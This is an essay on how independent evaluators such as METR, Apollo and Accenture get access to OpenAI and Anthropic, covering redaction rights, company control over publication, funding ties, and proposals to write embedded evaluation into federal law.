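METR's right to question redactions matters because a regulator can't draw any conclusion from a developer's silence if it doesn't know that the developer has something to hide. Once an evaluator announces that a redaction affects its conclusions, the regulator knows there is something to ask about. Apollo has a similar right, and can also say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo. But it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish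 it independently. This rule may protect OpenAI from unfounded claims, but it also gives the company some control over whether some of the most useful evidence is published.

Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and no evaluator is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers made the same complaint. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the terms may improve.

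Companies have real reasons for caution. Evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as valuable secrets can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. In the same report, Reuters said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication before the October agreement with METR. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

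Money is another way to influence an evaluator. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and evaluators have objected to commercial ties of this kind in an open letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system of funding and no standard for access or reporting. Anthropic's June framework would partly address this by requiring an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

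*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. A legal right of access would do more than another voluntary promise, because evaluators could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying that the company would shut them out. The law would also have to specify which agencies receive the findings that evaluators can't publish. Otherwise, a developer could open its files to an evaluator and still leave the regulator with only the public version.
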